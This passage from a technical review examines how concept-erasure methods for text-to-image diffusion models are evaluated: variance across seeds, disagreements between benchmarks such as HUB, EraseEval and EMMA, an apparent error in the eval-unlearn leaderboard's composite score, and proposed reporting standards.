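Error bars would also help, if the paper explains what they measure. The results tables of Chatthee and colleagues have none. The entanglement study has them, but they show the spread between the five targets, not between repeated runs. Fuchi and Takagi drew samples of COCO captions five times to see how sample size affects the CLIP Score, and used the results to justify using 1,000 captions instead of 30,000. This tests the effect of the choice of captions, but doesn't measure how much the scores would change if someone ran the erasure again.

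### Running the whole experiment again

Two recent studies repeated the training and the unlearning, though not for text-to-image models. They tested mainly image classifiers, and Lanyon and colleagues also tested a system for ranking search results and a small language model.

For the classifiers, Lanyon and colleagues trained the same network 75 times with different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every copy. If a study uses $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of its average score is

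$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets comes from differences between trained models and the second from differences between unlearning runs. Many papers use one trained model and several unlearning runs, which shrinks only the second term.

For UNSIR, a method that damages a network and then repairs it, accuracy on the forgotten class had an average variance of 38.6 between models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. Ten unlearning runs on one model would therefore give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for one run on each of ten models. Only the corrected version of SSD varied more. The other methods varied much less, and one that retrains with random labels gave almost identical results when it removed a whole class. In the language-model test, which used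 five training seeds, the results of some methods covered nearly the full range of possible scores.

Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, used ten seeds on networks that recognise celebrities' faces. When they removed a random 0.1% of the training pictures, one method's accuracy on those pictures, measured against a network retrained without them, had a standard deviation of 38 points across seeds. The forgotten set had at most 18 pictures, so one picture could shift the accuracy by more than five points. But chance in a set that small would produce a standard deviation of about 17 points at most, so much of the variation comes from the training, the unlearning and the choice of pictures. Andreou and colleagues say they report these results to demonstrate the software, not to rank the methods.

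These figures don't apply directly to concept erasure. Nearly everyone who tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from the same released weights, so differences between trained models don't explain why two papers disagree about that model. Those differences matter more for whether a ranking would hold on another base model.

Two runs of ESD or CA with different training seeds also give different edited models, while UCE's formula always gives the same weights for the same inputs. Neither seed study measures how large this variation is for text-to-image models. CA takes about five minutes per concept, so measuring it with ten repeated erasures would take less than an hour, plus the time to generate and judge the pictures.

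## The shared benchmarks and whether they agree

A shared benchmark should remove most of the differences described so far. One team runs every method with the same concepts, prompts, detectors and metrics, so a gap between two scores has fewer possible causes. Five broad benchmarks for concept erasure have appeared since 2024. They agree on some points, but one ranks FMN first on celebrities and another ranks it last.

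### Two benchmarks from 2024

*UnlearnCanvas* (2024) is built on pictures that each show a known object in a known painting style. It covers 80 concepts, counting styles and objects together. Since every picture has two labels, a tester who erases a style can score the result in three ways:

- **Unlearning accuracy (UA):** the share of pictures requested in the erased style that a classifier does not assign to that style
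- **In-domain retain accuracy (IRA):** the share of pictures in other styles that it assigns to the right style
- **Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA):** the share of pictures of objects that it assigns to the right object

When the target is an object, IRA measures accuracy on the other objects and CRA measures accuracy on styles. Higher is better for all three accuracies. Separating IRA from CRA is useful because a method that erases one style can damage similar styles while still drawing dogs well, and a single average would partly hide that. UnlearnCanvas doesn't specify how much each accuracy should count. It also uses only one prompt per concept, according to a comparison by Moon and colleagues.

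*Six-CD* (2024), the source of the in-prompt CLIP Score, covers six kinds of concept. Two are general (nudity and harmful content) and four are specific (celebrities, characters, objects and styles). General concepts can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't name them. For example, a prompt for a model in an oil painting produces a nude about 13% of the time. The paper calls such prompts "effective prompts" and links them to general concepts. Fuchi and Takagi found that specific concepts can appear unnamed too. When they prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a guitarist in front of a Paris landmark, it generated the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe.

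Both benchmarks could test only methods from 2024 or earlier, so their rankings are now mostly out of date. The three later benchmarks differ in almost every design choice.

| | HUB | EraseEval | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 33 | 18 | 206 |
| Methods | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.4, but 2.1 for FMN |
| Prompts | 16,000 per concept | written by GPT-4o for each concept | 36 to 51 per concept |
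| Who judges | a face detector, Q16 or a vision-language model | GPT-4o's captions plus a second model | a different classifier for each kind of concept |
| Overall score | average rank | geometric mean of four parts | none |

### HUB: no method wins everything

Moon and colleagues chose ten celebrities, ten styles, ten characters or other pieces of intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content as HUB's erasure targets. The benchmark's 15 tasks cover six perspectives: faithfulness (whether the target is gone and the pictures look good), alignment with the prompt, pinpoint-ness, robustness to other languages, robustness to attacks, and efficiency.

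Four methods lead on at least one measure. Receler is best at removing the target, whether the prompts are in English, translated or adversarial. UCE is best on both measures of image quality, on general alignment and on pinpoint-ness. CA best preserves the rest of a prompt that names the target, and SLD needs no training.

The results also vary by category. UCE left the target in 0.1% of pictures in the celebrity category, the lowest rate of the seven methods, but in 60.3% of those in the unsafe category, the highest. The unedited model's rate for unsafe content was 64.7%, so UCE barely changed it. CA was less effective when prompts were translated, leaving celebrities in 12.8% of pictures, compared with 2.2% for English prompts.

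The paper ranks the methods on nine measures and averages the ranks. UCE comes first with 2.8, ahead of Receler with 3.3. That result depends on how many measures of each type the average includes. Three of the nine test whether the target is gone, five cover quality and retention, and one covers efficiency. The next table groups the measures by type and gives erasure and retention equal weight, leaving efficiency out. Lower is better.

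| Method | Erasure (3 ranks) | Quality and retention (5 ranks) | Published average (9 ranks) | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 5.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Receler | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| SLD | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| CA | 7.0 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| ESD | 2.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| MACE | 3.7 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| SA | 3.7 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Receler now leads, and CA drops behind ESD. Ranks also don't show how large the gaps are. Receler, ESD and MACE rank fourth, fifth and sixth on the aesthetic score for pictures from target prompts, but their scores of 5.270, 5.265 and 5.262 are too close for anyone to notice the difference.

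### EraseEval: one celebrity can decide the order

Fuchi and Takagi rank methods separately in four categories. Receler leads on objects (0.877) and styles (0.790). The closed-form method LocoEdit leads on copyrighted content (0.898), but MACE (0.897) and FMN (0.896) are practically tied with it. FMN leads on celebrities (0.904), where Receler is seventh of 11 (0.856).

EraseEval fixes the metrics and the judging models but not the prompts. GPT-4o writes a prompt, the unedited model generates an image from it, and a smaller version of GPT-4o checks whether the target concept appears. If it doesn't, GPT-4o tries again, up to five times. This lets anyone test a new concept, but two teams testing the same concept would probably use different prompts unless one reused the other's.

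The celebrity ranking is based on four people: Donald Trump, Shinzo Abe, Emma Watson and Angela Merkel. Three methods failed badly on implicit prompts for Trump. ESD scored 0, SalUn 0.008 and CA 0.017, while FMN scored 0.730. The table gives the composite score without Trump, calculated from the published results for the other three people.

| Method | Published composite | Without Trump |
|---|---|---|
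| FMN | 0.904 (1st) | 0.900 (4th) |
| LocoEdit | 0.895 (2nd) | 0.898 (5th) |
| ESD | 0.852 (8th) | 0.915 (1st) |
| SalUn | 0.847 (9th) | 0.909 (2nd) |
| CA | 0.844 (10th) | 0.905 (3rd) |

There is no reason to exclude Trump, and a failure on him should count. But if one person out of four can move ESD from eighth place to first, the ranking is a poor guide to how these methods would do on a fifth person.

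The scores for the other three people also need careful reading, because once a target is gone, $M_2$ measures how closely the new picture resembles the old one. ESD scored 0.834 for Merkel and MACE 0.479, although both drew her too rarely to bring the score near zero. ESD may have scored higher because it changed the picture less, which is reasonable to reward but isn't more complete erasure.

### EMMA: more concepts, and no overall score

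Wei and colleagues test the erasure of 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. Of their 13 metrics, five measure erasure, two retention, three efficiency, one image quality and two social bias. On prompts that name the target, MACE is best at erasing objects and unsafe content, UCE at erasing celebrities and logos, and ESD at erasing styles.

They conclude that methods which map the target to something else (ESD, UCE and MACE) beat CA and FMN by a large margin at both erasing and retaining. Their results support this only for erasing. CA kept more similar objects (94.2%) and similar logos (46.0%) than any of the three, though it had erased very little when the targets were objects.

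EMMA also lets each method use its usual replacement concept. UCE turns "cat" into "animal", while MACE turns it into "sky". A classifier will rarely mistake a picture of sky for a cat, and Wei and colleagues attribute MACE's high score on objects partly to this unrelated replacement. However, sky would not suit a user who wanted some other animal in the picture.

The object classifier is less dependable on pictures from edited models. To choose it, the researchers labelled pictures by hand and compared three candidates using the Jaccard index. The index is the number of labels that the classifier and the person both gave, divided by the number that either gave. If a person lists a cat and a couch, and the classifier lists a cat, a couch and a book, the index is 2/3. The chosen classifier scored 0.970 on pictures from the unedited model but 0.653 to 0.698 on pictures from three edited ones.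 The other two candidates fell to between 0.35 and 0.52. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, because the edited models also received implicit prompts. The index covers every object in the picture, so it doesn't give the error rate for the erased object.

No other benchmark among the five has EMMA's measure of social bias. For gender, it takes pictures of "a person" and asks whether they look more like the same model's pictures of a man or of a woman:

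$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\text{sim}(\text{neutral}_i,\text{male}_i)-\text{sim}(\text{neutral}_i,\text{female}_i)\big]$$

A positive score means that the neutral pictures look more like the male ones. The ethnicity measure compares Black and Asian people with white people in the same way. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplifies both kinds of bias, but their table supports this only for gender. When CLIP measures similarity, ESD raises the gender score from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014 in all five domains, but it lowers the score for Black people in all five and never raises the score for Asian people. When they measured structural similarity instead, the gender score fell in four of the five domains.

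### Where the rankings agree

CA, ESD, UCE and MACE appear in all three later benchmarks. The table ranks them from best to worst in each. The HUB and EMMA rankings use the share of pictures without the target, on prompts that generally name it. The EraseEval ranking uses the composite score.

| Category | HUB | EMMA | EraseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | UCE, MACE, CA, ESD | UCE, MACE, ESD, CA | MACE, UCE, ESD, CA |
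| Styles | ESD, MACE, UCE, CA | ESD, MACE, UCE, CA | UCE, MACE, CA, ESD |
| Characters, logos | UCE, ESD, MACE, CA | UCE, ESD, MACE, CA | MACE, UCE, ESD, CA |
| Objects | not tested | MACE, ESD, UCE, CA | UCE, MACE, ESD, CA |
| Unsafe content | ESD, MACE, CA, UCE | MACE, ESD, UCE, CA | not tested |

HUB and EMMA agree well on how erasure methods rank. They have four methods and four categories in common, which gives 24 pairwise comparisons (six per category), and they order the two methods the same way in 21. This agreement is more impressive given that the benchmarks use different prompts, detectors and versions of Stable Diffusion, and that EMMA's copyright category consists of logos while HUB's includes cartoon characters.

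EMMA and HUB disagree on three comparisons. Two are on unsafe content: ESD and MACE are close to tied in both benchmarks, while CA and UCE differ by three percentage points in EMMA and over 16 in HUB. The clearest conflict is on celebrities, where CA beats ESD by about six points in HUB but loses by about 26 in EMMA.

They also agree fairly well on retention. HUB's pinpoint-ness and EMMA's score for similar concepts rank 19 of 24 pairs of methods the same way. ESD comes last of the four methods in every category of both, so its damage to related concepts is one of the better-supported findings in the field. All five disagreements involve MACE. EMMA ranks it first on similar celebrities and styles, while HUB ranks it third. HUB's related concepts are dictionary words and EMMA's are other celebrities and painters, so MACE may protect celebrities and painters better than ordinary things.

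EraseEval agrees less well with EMMA. Its composite orders 15 of 24 pairs the same way as EMMA's named prompts, compared with 12 expected by chance, partly because the composite also includes retention and implicit prompts. Implicit prompts are probably the main cause of the disagreement on styles, where ESD ranks first in EMMA and last in EraseEval. EMMA doesn't filter its implicit prompts as EraseEval does. When prompts described a style, EMMA's classifier found the style missing from 81% to 89% of the pictures even before the model was edited.

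Moon and colleagues tested the effect of prompts more cleanly by running the same seven methods on two sets of unsafe prompts, the older I2P collection and their own HUB set. SLD ranked first on I2P but third on HUB, while SA, the method based on continual learning, ranked fifth on I2P but second on HUB. UCE ranked last on both.

Even training time depends on the benchmark. For erasing one celebrity, HUB reports 137 minutes for MACE and 106 for ESD, while EMMA reports 91 seconds for MACE and about 13 minutes for ESD. MACE is therefore slower than ESD in HUB but almost nine times faster in EMMA. HUB's figure includes preparing the training data, which may explain much of the difference.

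### FMN and the celebrities

FMN's scores conflict more sharply. In EraseEval, it scored between 0.965 and 0.973 on named prompts for all four celebrities, so the judge found the person in none of the pictures. In EMMA, the detector missed the named celebrity in only 22.0% of FMN's pictures, and it also missed them in 9.5% of the unedited model's pictures. Adjusted for those baseline misses, FMN's removal rate was about 14% of the original appearances.

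The choice of celebrities can't easily explain this. None of EraseEval's four people is among EMMA's 50, so nobody can compare results for the same person. But EMMA's average of 22% fits EraseEval's result best if FMN works perfectly on 22% of celebrities and never on the rest. Even then, the probability that FMN would erase four randomly chosen celebrities is $0.22^4$, or about 0.2%.

The base model is a more plausible cause. Wei and colleagues ran FMN on Stable Diffusion 2.1, while Fuchi and Takagi ran it on 1.4. Sun and colleagues also ran it on 1.4, but erased ten celebrities together. Their detector still recognised the celebrities in 44.9% of the images, compared with 94.4% before erasure, so FMN removed about half of the appearances. That is much better than in EMMA and much worse than in EraseEval. Rerunning FMN on version 1.4 for all 50 of EMMA's celebrities would test whether the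 base model is the cause, and would take about five hours of training at EMMA's reported speed.

EraseEval's judge is another possible reason the benchmarks disagree, because it counts an erasure as failed only if two models both find the concept in the picture. GPT-4o, which writes the caption, is told to describe objects, styles and positions, but isn't told to name the person. Fuchi and Takagi also warn that safety training can stop such models from responding as expected. If the caption describes "a woman in a red coat" without naming her, the erasure counts as successful whatever the second model finds.

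The results are consistent with a lenient judge. All 11 methods, including CA, passed on all four celebrities, even though CA left the person recognisable in 29% of EMMA's pictures. But the judge recognised Trump in pictures from implicit prompts, so it can identify at least one of the four. The simplest check is to run it on the unedited model's pictures for the same named prompts. It should find the celebrity in nearly all of them. If it doesn't, the high scores on these prompts are weak evidence of erasure for any method. Fuchi and Takagi don't report this baseline.

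The prompts could matter too. EMMA uses prompts for "a photo of" the person, while EraseEval has GPT-4o write prompts that lean towards the fantastical. A face in a surreal scene is harder to draw accurately and harder to recognise. The code also differs. Fuchi and Takagi rewrote every method in a common software library, while Wei and colleagues followed FMN's original implementation. Running both versions of FMN on the same celebrity would show whether the difference in code matters.

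### ESD and the animals

ESD shows the opposite pattern. EraseEval found that ESD failed on every picture of a cat, dog or frog, while EMMA found that it erased named objects in 89.7% of pictures.

These two results could both be correct. EMMA's figure is an average over 79 objects, including cat and dog but not frog. ESD could score about 89.7% by failing completely on eight objects and succeeding completely on the other 71, and cat and dog could be two of the eight. Scores for individual objects would show whether they are, but the paper's main results are averages.

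Other evidence makes that explanation unlikely. ESD did much better on cats in M-ErasureBench, and Sun and colleagues report that only 11.8% of pictures still showed a cat. But their figure is probably not a new measurement. Their results for UCE and MACE on "automobile" match those in the 2024 MACE paper to the hundredth of a percentage point, so they seem to have copied the older methods' results instead of rerunning them. Researchers often do this to save time, but several papers can then repeat one measurement and appear to confirm it.

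Both benchmarks ran ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and EraseEval's strict detection rule can't explain its high failure rate. The remaining explanations are again the prompts and the way each team trained ESD. Harder prompts alone would have to raise the failure rate a lot. Even on long descriptions, EMMA's toughest test for objects, 61.7% of ESD's images did not contain the target.

Results for MACE also disagree. After erasure, a cat still appeared in about 80% of pictures in EraseEval, but in only 2.2% in the MACE paper. The choice of replacement concept may be responsible. The original MACE set-up, which EMMA follows, replaces objects with "sky". Fuchi and Takagi had GPT-4o choose the replacements for EraseEval, and it may have picked something closer to a cat. This can't explain ESD's failure, because ESD doesn't use a replacement in this way.

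The two teams could find the cause by exchanging material. Each has an ESD model with "cat" erased and its own test, which makes four combinations:

| | EraseEval's prompts and judge | EMMA's prompts and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchi and Takagi's ESD model | target always present | unknown |
| Wei and colleagues' ESD model | unknown | 89.7% erased, averaged over 79 objects |

If the first model also fails EMMA's test, the cause is the code or the training settings; otherwise it is the prompts or the judge. The same exchange would work for FMN, with an extra step to account for the difference in base model.

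### Have the benchmarks narrowed the spread of metrics?

Each shared benchmark makes results comparable among the methods it tests. EraseEval tests 11 methods on one base model with one set of measures, whereas the methods' own papers had used different metrics. HUB does the same for seven methods.

The range of measures has grown as new benchmarks have appeared. UnlearnCanvas added three accuracies, Six-CD added the in-prompt CLIP Score, EraseEval added four parts and a composite, and HUB and EMMA each added several more measures. Narrower benchmarks, such as EraseBench and SEE for related concepts, have added others.

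Some scores are easy to convert. For example, a target proportion of 0.10 in HUB corresponds to an erasing ability of 90 in EMMA. EraseEval's $M_1$ is harder to convert because it combines detection with caption similarity.

The benchmarks also share few concepts. Only five of EraseEval's 18 are in EMMA: cat, dog, Van Gogh, Monet and Hokusai. They lack recent methods too. Even EMMA, the newest of the five benchmarks, tests only five methods, all from 2023 or 2024 according to its comparison table. Anyone who proposes a method in 2026 therefore has to run recent competitors themselves to get scores to compare with.

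### What method papers use in 2026

None of the three 2026 method papers compared earlier uses any of the five broad benchmarks for its main experiments. Each reuses parts of older tests instead.

| Paper | Broad benchmark | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | none | a celebrity test from SPEED, a 2026 closed-form method; MACE's kind of test for objects; three existing sets of prompts for nudity |
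| Chatthee and colleagues | none | categories from the SUMA paper, with new concepts; 50 celebrities to keep, following MACE |
| Wu and colleagues | none | tests for celebrities, styles and objects or characters, adapted from MACE and SPEED |

Three papers are too few to show how common this is, but the older inventory of 20 method papers fits the same pattern. Only one of the 20, SAeUron, reports UnlearnCanvas's full set of accuracies.

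Some of the reluctance is reasonable. Chatthee and colleagues wanted a more varied set of concepts, and the main rankings in HUB, EraseEval and EMMA don't cover the successive erasures that Wu and colleagues study.

Cost probably matters as well. Besides the pictures for its own prompts, HUB needs 30,000 from COCO captions and 1,000 of neighbouring words for every edited model. With one picture per prompt, that comes to

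$$33\times(16{,}000+30{,}000+1{,}000)\approx1.55\text{ million pictures}$$

for each method. At the 2.5 seconds per picture that Wei and colleagues measured for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, one graphics card would need about 45 days. EMMA's tests of erasing and retaining take roughly 277,000 pictures, or eight days. EraseEval takes a little over 18,000, or about half a day, and Fuchi and Takagi spent only about $30 on outside models for their whole study. But EraseEval is cheap partly because it uses few concepts and few pictures of each, which is also why a single celebrity can reorder its results.

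The tests from the MACE paper have become a partial standard, but nobody has kept them fixed. Three papers used unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images of celebrities that erasure was supposed to leave alone, and measured how often a detector recognised them. The MACE paper reports 93.9%, Sun and colleagues 97.5% and Wu and colleagues 70.6%. Wu and colleagues used a vision-language model as the detector, while the other two papers used a face detector, so versions of the same test can give scores 27 points apart even on an unedited model.

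## Shared software, leaderboards and reporting rules

Scores on the MACE tests diverged because each team wrote its own version of the tests. Shared software can prevent this, since everyone runs the same program. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced a toolkit for unsafe-content erasure. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general toolkit, an open-source Python library with 12 erasure methods and nine metrics.

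### One interface for twelve methods

Eval-unlearn puts each method inside a wrapper, code that gives every method the same `generate()` command. The rest of the program only sends prompts and receives pictures, however the method works internally. Each metric takes the pictures in batches, keeps a running count and computes a score at the end.

To run a test, a user writes a short file that names the method, the target, the metrics and their settings. The program checks the settings before it loads a model, then saves the scores with the full configuration. Mansi and colleagues also pin each method to one release, so a later change to its code can't silently change the results. Anyone can add a method or metric without editing the core program.

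Pinned code can also preserve mistakes. The averaging error described earlier, which Lanyon and colleagues found, was in the published code for SSD, one of the 12 methods. Mansi and colleagues don't mention whether their version of SSD corrects it.

Some differences between methods remain. All of them run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 except SLD, which uses a variant fine-tuned for safety. The default settings come from common conventions or from each method's own paper, so each method runs at roughly the strength its developers preferred rather than at a matched strength. The program searches for some adversarial prompts on first use, and saving them is optional, so two users could attack the same method with different prompts unless they share the saved file.

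The library also can't run every combination of its 12 methods and nine metrics on every concept. According to *Concepts*, part of Eval-Learn's documentation, UCE works only for nudity, violence and dogs, and one of the composite metrics works only for nudity. Users can test Van Gogh's style with UA-IRA, the average of unlearning accuracy and in-domain retain accuracy, but Eval-Learn's *UA-IRA* tells them to supply both sets of prompts themselves.

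### What the nudity leaderboard shows

Eval-Learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* compares all 12 methods on one target, nudity. The table lists eight of them. TraSCE and Concept Steerers intervene during generation.

| Method | ASR, I2P | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | ASR, MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 157.9 | 25.48 |
| MACE | 4% | 0% | 8% | 133.2 | 26.35 |
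| SLD | 2% | 0% | 0% | 133.4 | 25.80 |
| UCE | 6% | 10% | 8% | 129.7 | 27.16 |
| ESD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 242.1 | 21.36 |
| CA | 20% | 20% | 50% | 126.8 | 26.13 |
| TraSCE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 231.0 | 16.69 |
| Concept Steerers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 236.6 | 15.62 |

ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers had no detected nudity on any of the three prompt sets, but they also have the three worst FIDs and the three worst CLIP Scores of all 12 methods. They would rank joint first in a paper that reported only attack success and last in one that reported only FID. CA has the second-best FID but the highest rate of nudity.

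The smaller gaps are much less reliable. The steps between the published rates suggest that they are based on about 50 pictures for I2P, 10 for Ring-A-Bell and 12 for MMA-Diffusion. A method with a true failure rate of 26% on Ring-A-Bell prompts would have about a 5% chance of no failures in 10 pictures. On I2P, SSD and SLD probably differ by a single picture.

The FIDs also seem to come from small samples. Eval-Learn's *FID* gives 10 to 30 as typical for an unedited model and warns that scores from 50 pictures or fewer are not meaningful. Every method on the leaderboard scores above 126, even CA, which changes the model too little to erase nudity reliably. The three worst methods probably do severely degrade image quality, because their CLIP Scores fall too, but the difference between 127 and 133 means little.

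### A composite that seems to count one part backwards

The leaderboard ranks the methods by a composite of safety $S$ and quality $Q$:

$$\text{BenchScore}(\alpha)=\alpha S+(1-\alpha)Q$$

It scores each method at $\alpha=0.6$ and at $\alpha=0.4$, then ranks the methods by the average of the two scores. SSD beats MACE by 0.824 to 0.796 at $\alpha=0.6$, which gives safety more weight, but trails it by 0.792 to 0.812 at $\alpha=0.4$, which gives quality more weight. Their order switches at an $\alpha$ of about 0.48.

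Eval-Learn doesn't say on the leaderboard how it calculates $S$ and $Q$, but a reader can recover both from the two published scores:

$$S=3\,\text{BenchScore}(0.6)-2\,\text{BenchScore}(0.4),\qquad Q=3\,\text{BenchScore}(0.4)-2\,\text{BenchScore}(0.6)$$

The $S$ and $Q$ scores for all 12 methods fit the following rule to within rounding. Each measure is rescaled so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. $S$ is then the average of the three attack success rates in the table and unlearning accuracy, and $Q$ is the average of FID, CLIP Score, retain accuracy and TIFA, which uses questions about the picture to check whether it matches the prompt.

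The fit works only if a lower unlearning accuracy raises $S$. For example, SLD and SAeUron both get the maximum score for retain accuracy, so SLD's higher UA-IRA (0.75 against 0.50) must come from higher unlearning accuracy. But SLD scores only 0.29 on the unlearning accuracy part of $S$, while SAeUron scores 1. Eval-Learn's documentation defines unlearning accuracy the same way as UnlearnCanvas, so higher should be better.

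This is an inference from the published numbers, and only the leaderboard's code could confirm it. If it is right, reversing that one part changes the winner.

| Method | Published average | Average with unlearning accuracy turned round |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.808 (1st) | 0.754 (3rd) |
| MACE | 0.804 (2nd) | 0.822 (2nd) |
| SLD | 0.772 (3rd) | 0.825 (1st) |
| UCE | 0.759 (4th) | 0.741 (4th) |
| ESD | 0.595 (9th) | 0.613 (7th) |
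| Concept Steerers | 0.423 (12th) | 0.548 (9th) |

The new leader, SLD, is also the only method with a different base model. Another drawback of rescaling against the best and worst methods is that adding a method can change the order of the others. Suppose someone adds a method that fails on 60% of I2P prompts and is neither best nor worst on any other measure. MACE, which fails on 4%, then gets a higher rescaled score, and its published average rises to 0.821, above SSD's 0.808, although neither method's images have changed.

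Mansi and colleagues report that automated tests run 99.82% of the library's code. Such tests catch many programming errors, but they can't show whether a composite score rewards the right thing. A reader could find this problem only because the leaderboard publishes the separate measures next to the composite.

### Who runs the test, and who has seen it

Benitez Pereira and colleagues set out a standard for shared evaluations called the *common task framework*. It consists of public training data, competitors with the same task, and a referee who scores every entry on test data the competitors have never seen. Scores are comparable because every entry goes through the same process.

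A concept erasure evaluation with a hidden test would publish the base model, some practice concepts and some practice prompts. Existing benchmarks supply much of this material but have no hidden test.

| Benchmark | Who runs the methods | Are the tests hidden from competitors? |
|---|---|---|
| HUB, EraseEval, EMMA | the benchmark's own researchers | no |
| UnlearnCanvas | its own researchers, with automatic scoring of submissions planned | no |
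| eval-unlearn | its maintainers, after they accept a contributor's code | no, it uses public prompt sets and known attacks |
| Genμ challenge | outside teams | no, the prompts were public before the deadline |

OPTML Group's *UnlearnCanvas* promises automatic scoring in "the future". Eval-unlearn comes closest to providing neutral comparisons, because its maintainers run every new method under the same conditions. EraseEval has some protection against methods being tuned to its prompts, because a language model can write new ones for each test, though the procedure for writing them is public.

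A hidden test of erasure would need to hide the concepts as well as the prompts, because a developer who knows that the target is Van Gogh can adjust the settings until that one edit looks good. If developers submit code instead of an edited model, the test's organizers can use it to erase concepts the developers did not choose and see whether the method works without hand-tuning.

### The challenge at ICCV 2025

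The closest thing to an open competition was the Generative Machine Unlearning Challenge, or Genμ, at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025. According to its announcement, teams had until 1 August to edit Stable Diffusion 1.4 and received prompts for concepts to forget, concepts to keep and "adjacent" concepts close to the target. Teams could erase one concept per model, several at once, or several in sequence, according to Genμ Challenge's *About the Challenge*.

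The main metric was the Erasing-Retention-Robustness score (ERR). Genμ Challenge's *Evaluation Methodology* defines it as the harmonic mean of five accuracies:

$$\text{ERR}=\frac{5}{A_{\text{fgt}}^{-1}+A_{\text{ret}}^{-1}+A_{\text{adj}}^{-1}+A_{\text{ind}}^{-1}+A_{\text{adv}}^{-1}}$$

The parts of the score measure how well the model forgets the targets, keeps unrelated concepts, keeps adjacent ones, resists prompts written to bring the target back, and resists adversarial prompts. If teams tied, the team that changed the model's weights least won. That tie-breaker would favour any method that works during generation, since such methods don't change the weights.

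The organizers published baseline scores for 20 concepts, which average 0.60 for a method called FADE, 0.47 for both ESD and CA, and 0.45 for FMN. FADE scores highest on all 20. Its developers include Kartik Thakral, the first author of the challenge paper, so an independent run would make the result more convincing. ESD and CA tie overall, but CA scores higher on all five styles and ESD on four of the five scenes. The organizers give only the composite score for each concept, so readers can't tell which of its five parts causes these differences.

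According to the Genμ Challenge website, the three highest-scoring teams could co-author a paper on the challenge if they beat the baseline. *Genm* (Thakral, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark and the baselines, but its abstract names no winning team, and no ranking of the entries appears to be public. The challenge has therefore added another benchmark but, as far as is publicly known, has not produced an independent comparison of new methods.

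ERR also gained a second definition within about a year. Eval-Learn's ERR has three parts, for forgetting, retention and resistance to adversarial prompts. If a model scores 0.9 on everything except adjacent concepts, where it scores 0.3, its ERR is 0.64 in the challenge and 0.90 in eval-unlearn, which doesn't test adjacent concepts. The retention part of eval-unlearn also uses at most 20 prompts, so if a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

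### I-CARE's result templates

I-CARE standardizes how researchers report damage to related concepts but leaves the choice of models and concepts open. It defines a set of *result templates*, each with a name, a fixed list of inputs and a fixed output that other software can read.

One template, InterferenceMatrix, takes a base model, a set of concepts, an erasure method and a measure of damage. It outputs a grid with a row for each erased concept and a column for each concept tested afterwards. The cell in the George W. Bush row and the Tony Blair column shows how much erasing Bush damaged pictures of Blair, and the diagonal shows how much each erased concept changed. Another template compares methods and must give the mean, the median, the standard deviation, the number of values and the values themselves, so readers who prefer a different average can calculate it.

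The templates also make it easy to repeat an analysis. Benitez Pereira and colleagues ran one of them 180 times to see whether erasing a concept does more damage to similar concepts. No measure of similarity predicted damage well across all their methods and sets of concepts. But when SPARE erased scenes, the scene most similar to the erased one was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance.

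A fixed format can still give a misleading ranking. The CountSignificantRelationship template counts how often damage varies significantly with an attribute, such as a person's occupation, and treats a lower count as better. MUNBa has the lowest count of the three methods even though it does by far the most damage. A method that harms everyone about equally will get a low count, so readers also need to see the total damage.

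### A minimum report

A full standard may take years, but authors could already publish enough for others to see why two scores differ. The table lists what they would need to publish, with one item for each main source of difference, and shows whether eval-unlearn's paper, documentation and nudity leaderboard provide it. These sources warrant a demanding test because their purpose is fair comparison.

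| What to report | What eval-unlearn gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Stable Diffusion 1.4, except for SLD | results for SLD on the same model |
| Method settings | defaults, with a log for each run | the settings beside each leaderboard score |
| List of target concepts | nudity | nothing, but one target says little about others |
| Full prompts | names of the prompt sets and attacks | the exact prompts behind each score |
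| Seeds and image counts | a seed in the example file, default limits | the seeds and counts behind each score |
| Detector, version, threshold and label set | NudeNet at 0.5 | the version and the label set |
| Reference set for FID | COCO photographs | the number used on the leaderboard |
| The base model's own scores | a way to run an unedited model | the scores |
| Separate erasure and retention measures | separate columns for most measures | unlearning and retain accuracy, which share a column |
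| Uncertainty | nothing | error bars or repeated runs |
| Released images | nothing | all images, which the program discards after scoring |

The detector's threshold comes from Eval-Learn's *ASR I2P*, which also has a default limit of 500 prompts, about ten times as many as the leaderboard seems to use. A study that publishes a composite score should include the exact formula, as the case of unlearning accuracy shows.

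Several of the gaps would be easy to fill. The maintainers could run unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 through the same tests and add a row for it, so readers would know how much of an FID of 130 comes from the test itself. They could also print the image counts. Repeated runs take more work, but they are central to the software Andreou and colleagues built for image classifiers. It uses separate seeds for training, unlearning and evaluation, so a user can measure how much each stage adds to the spread in results.

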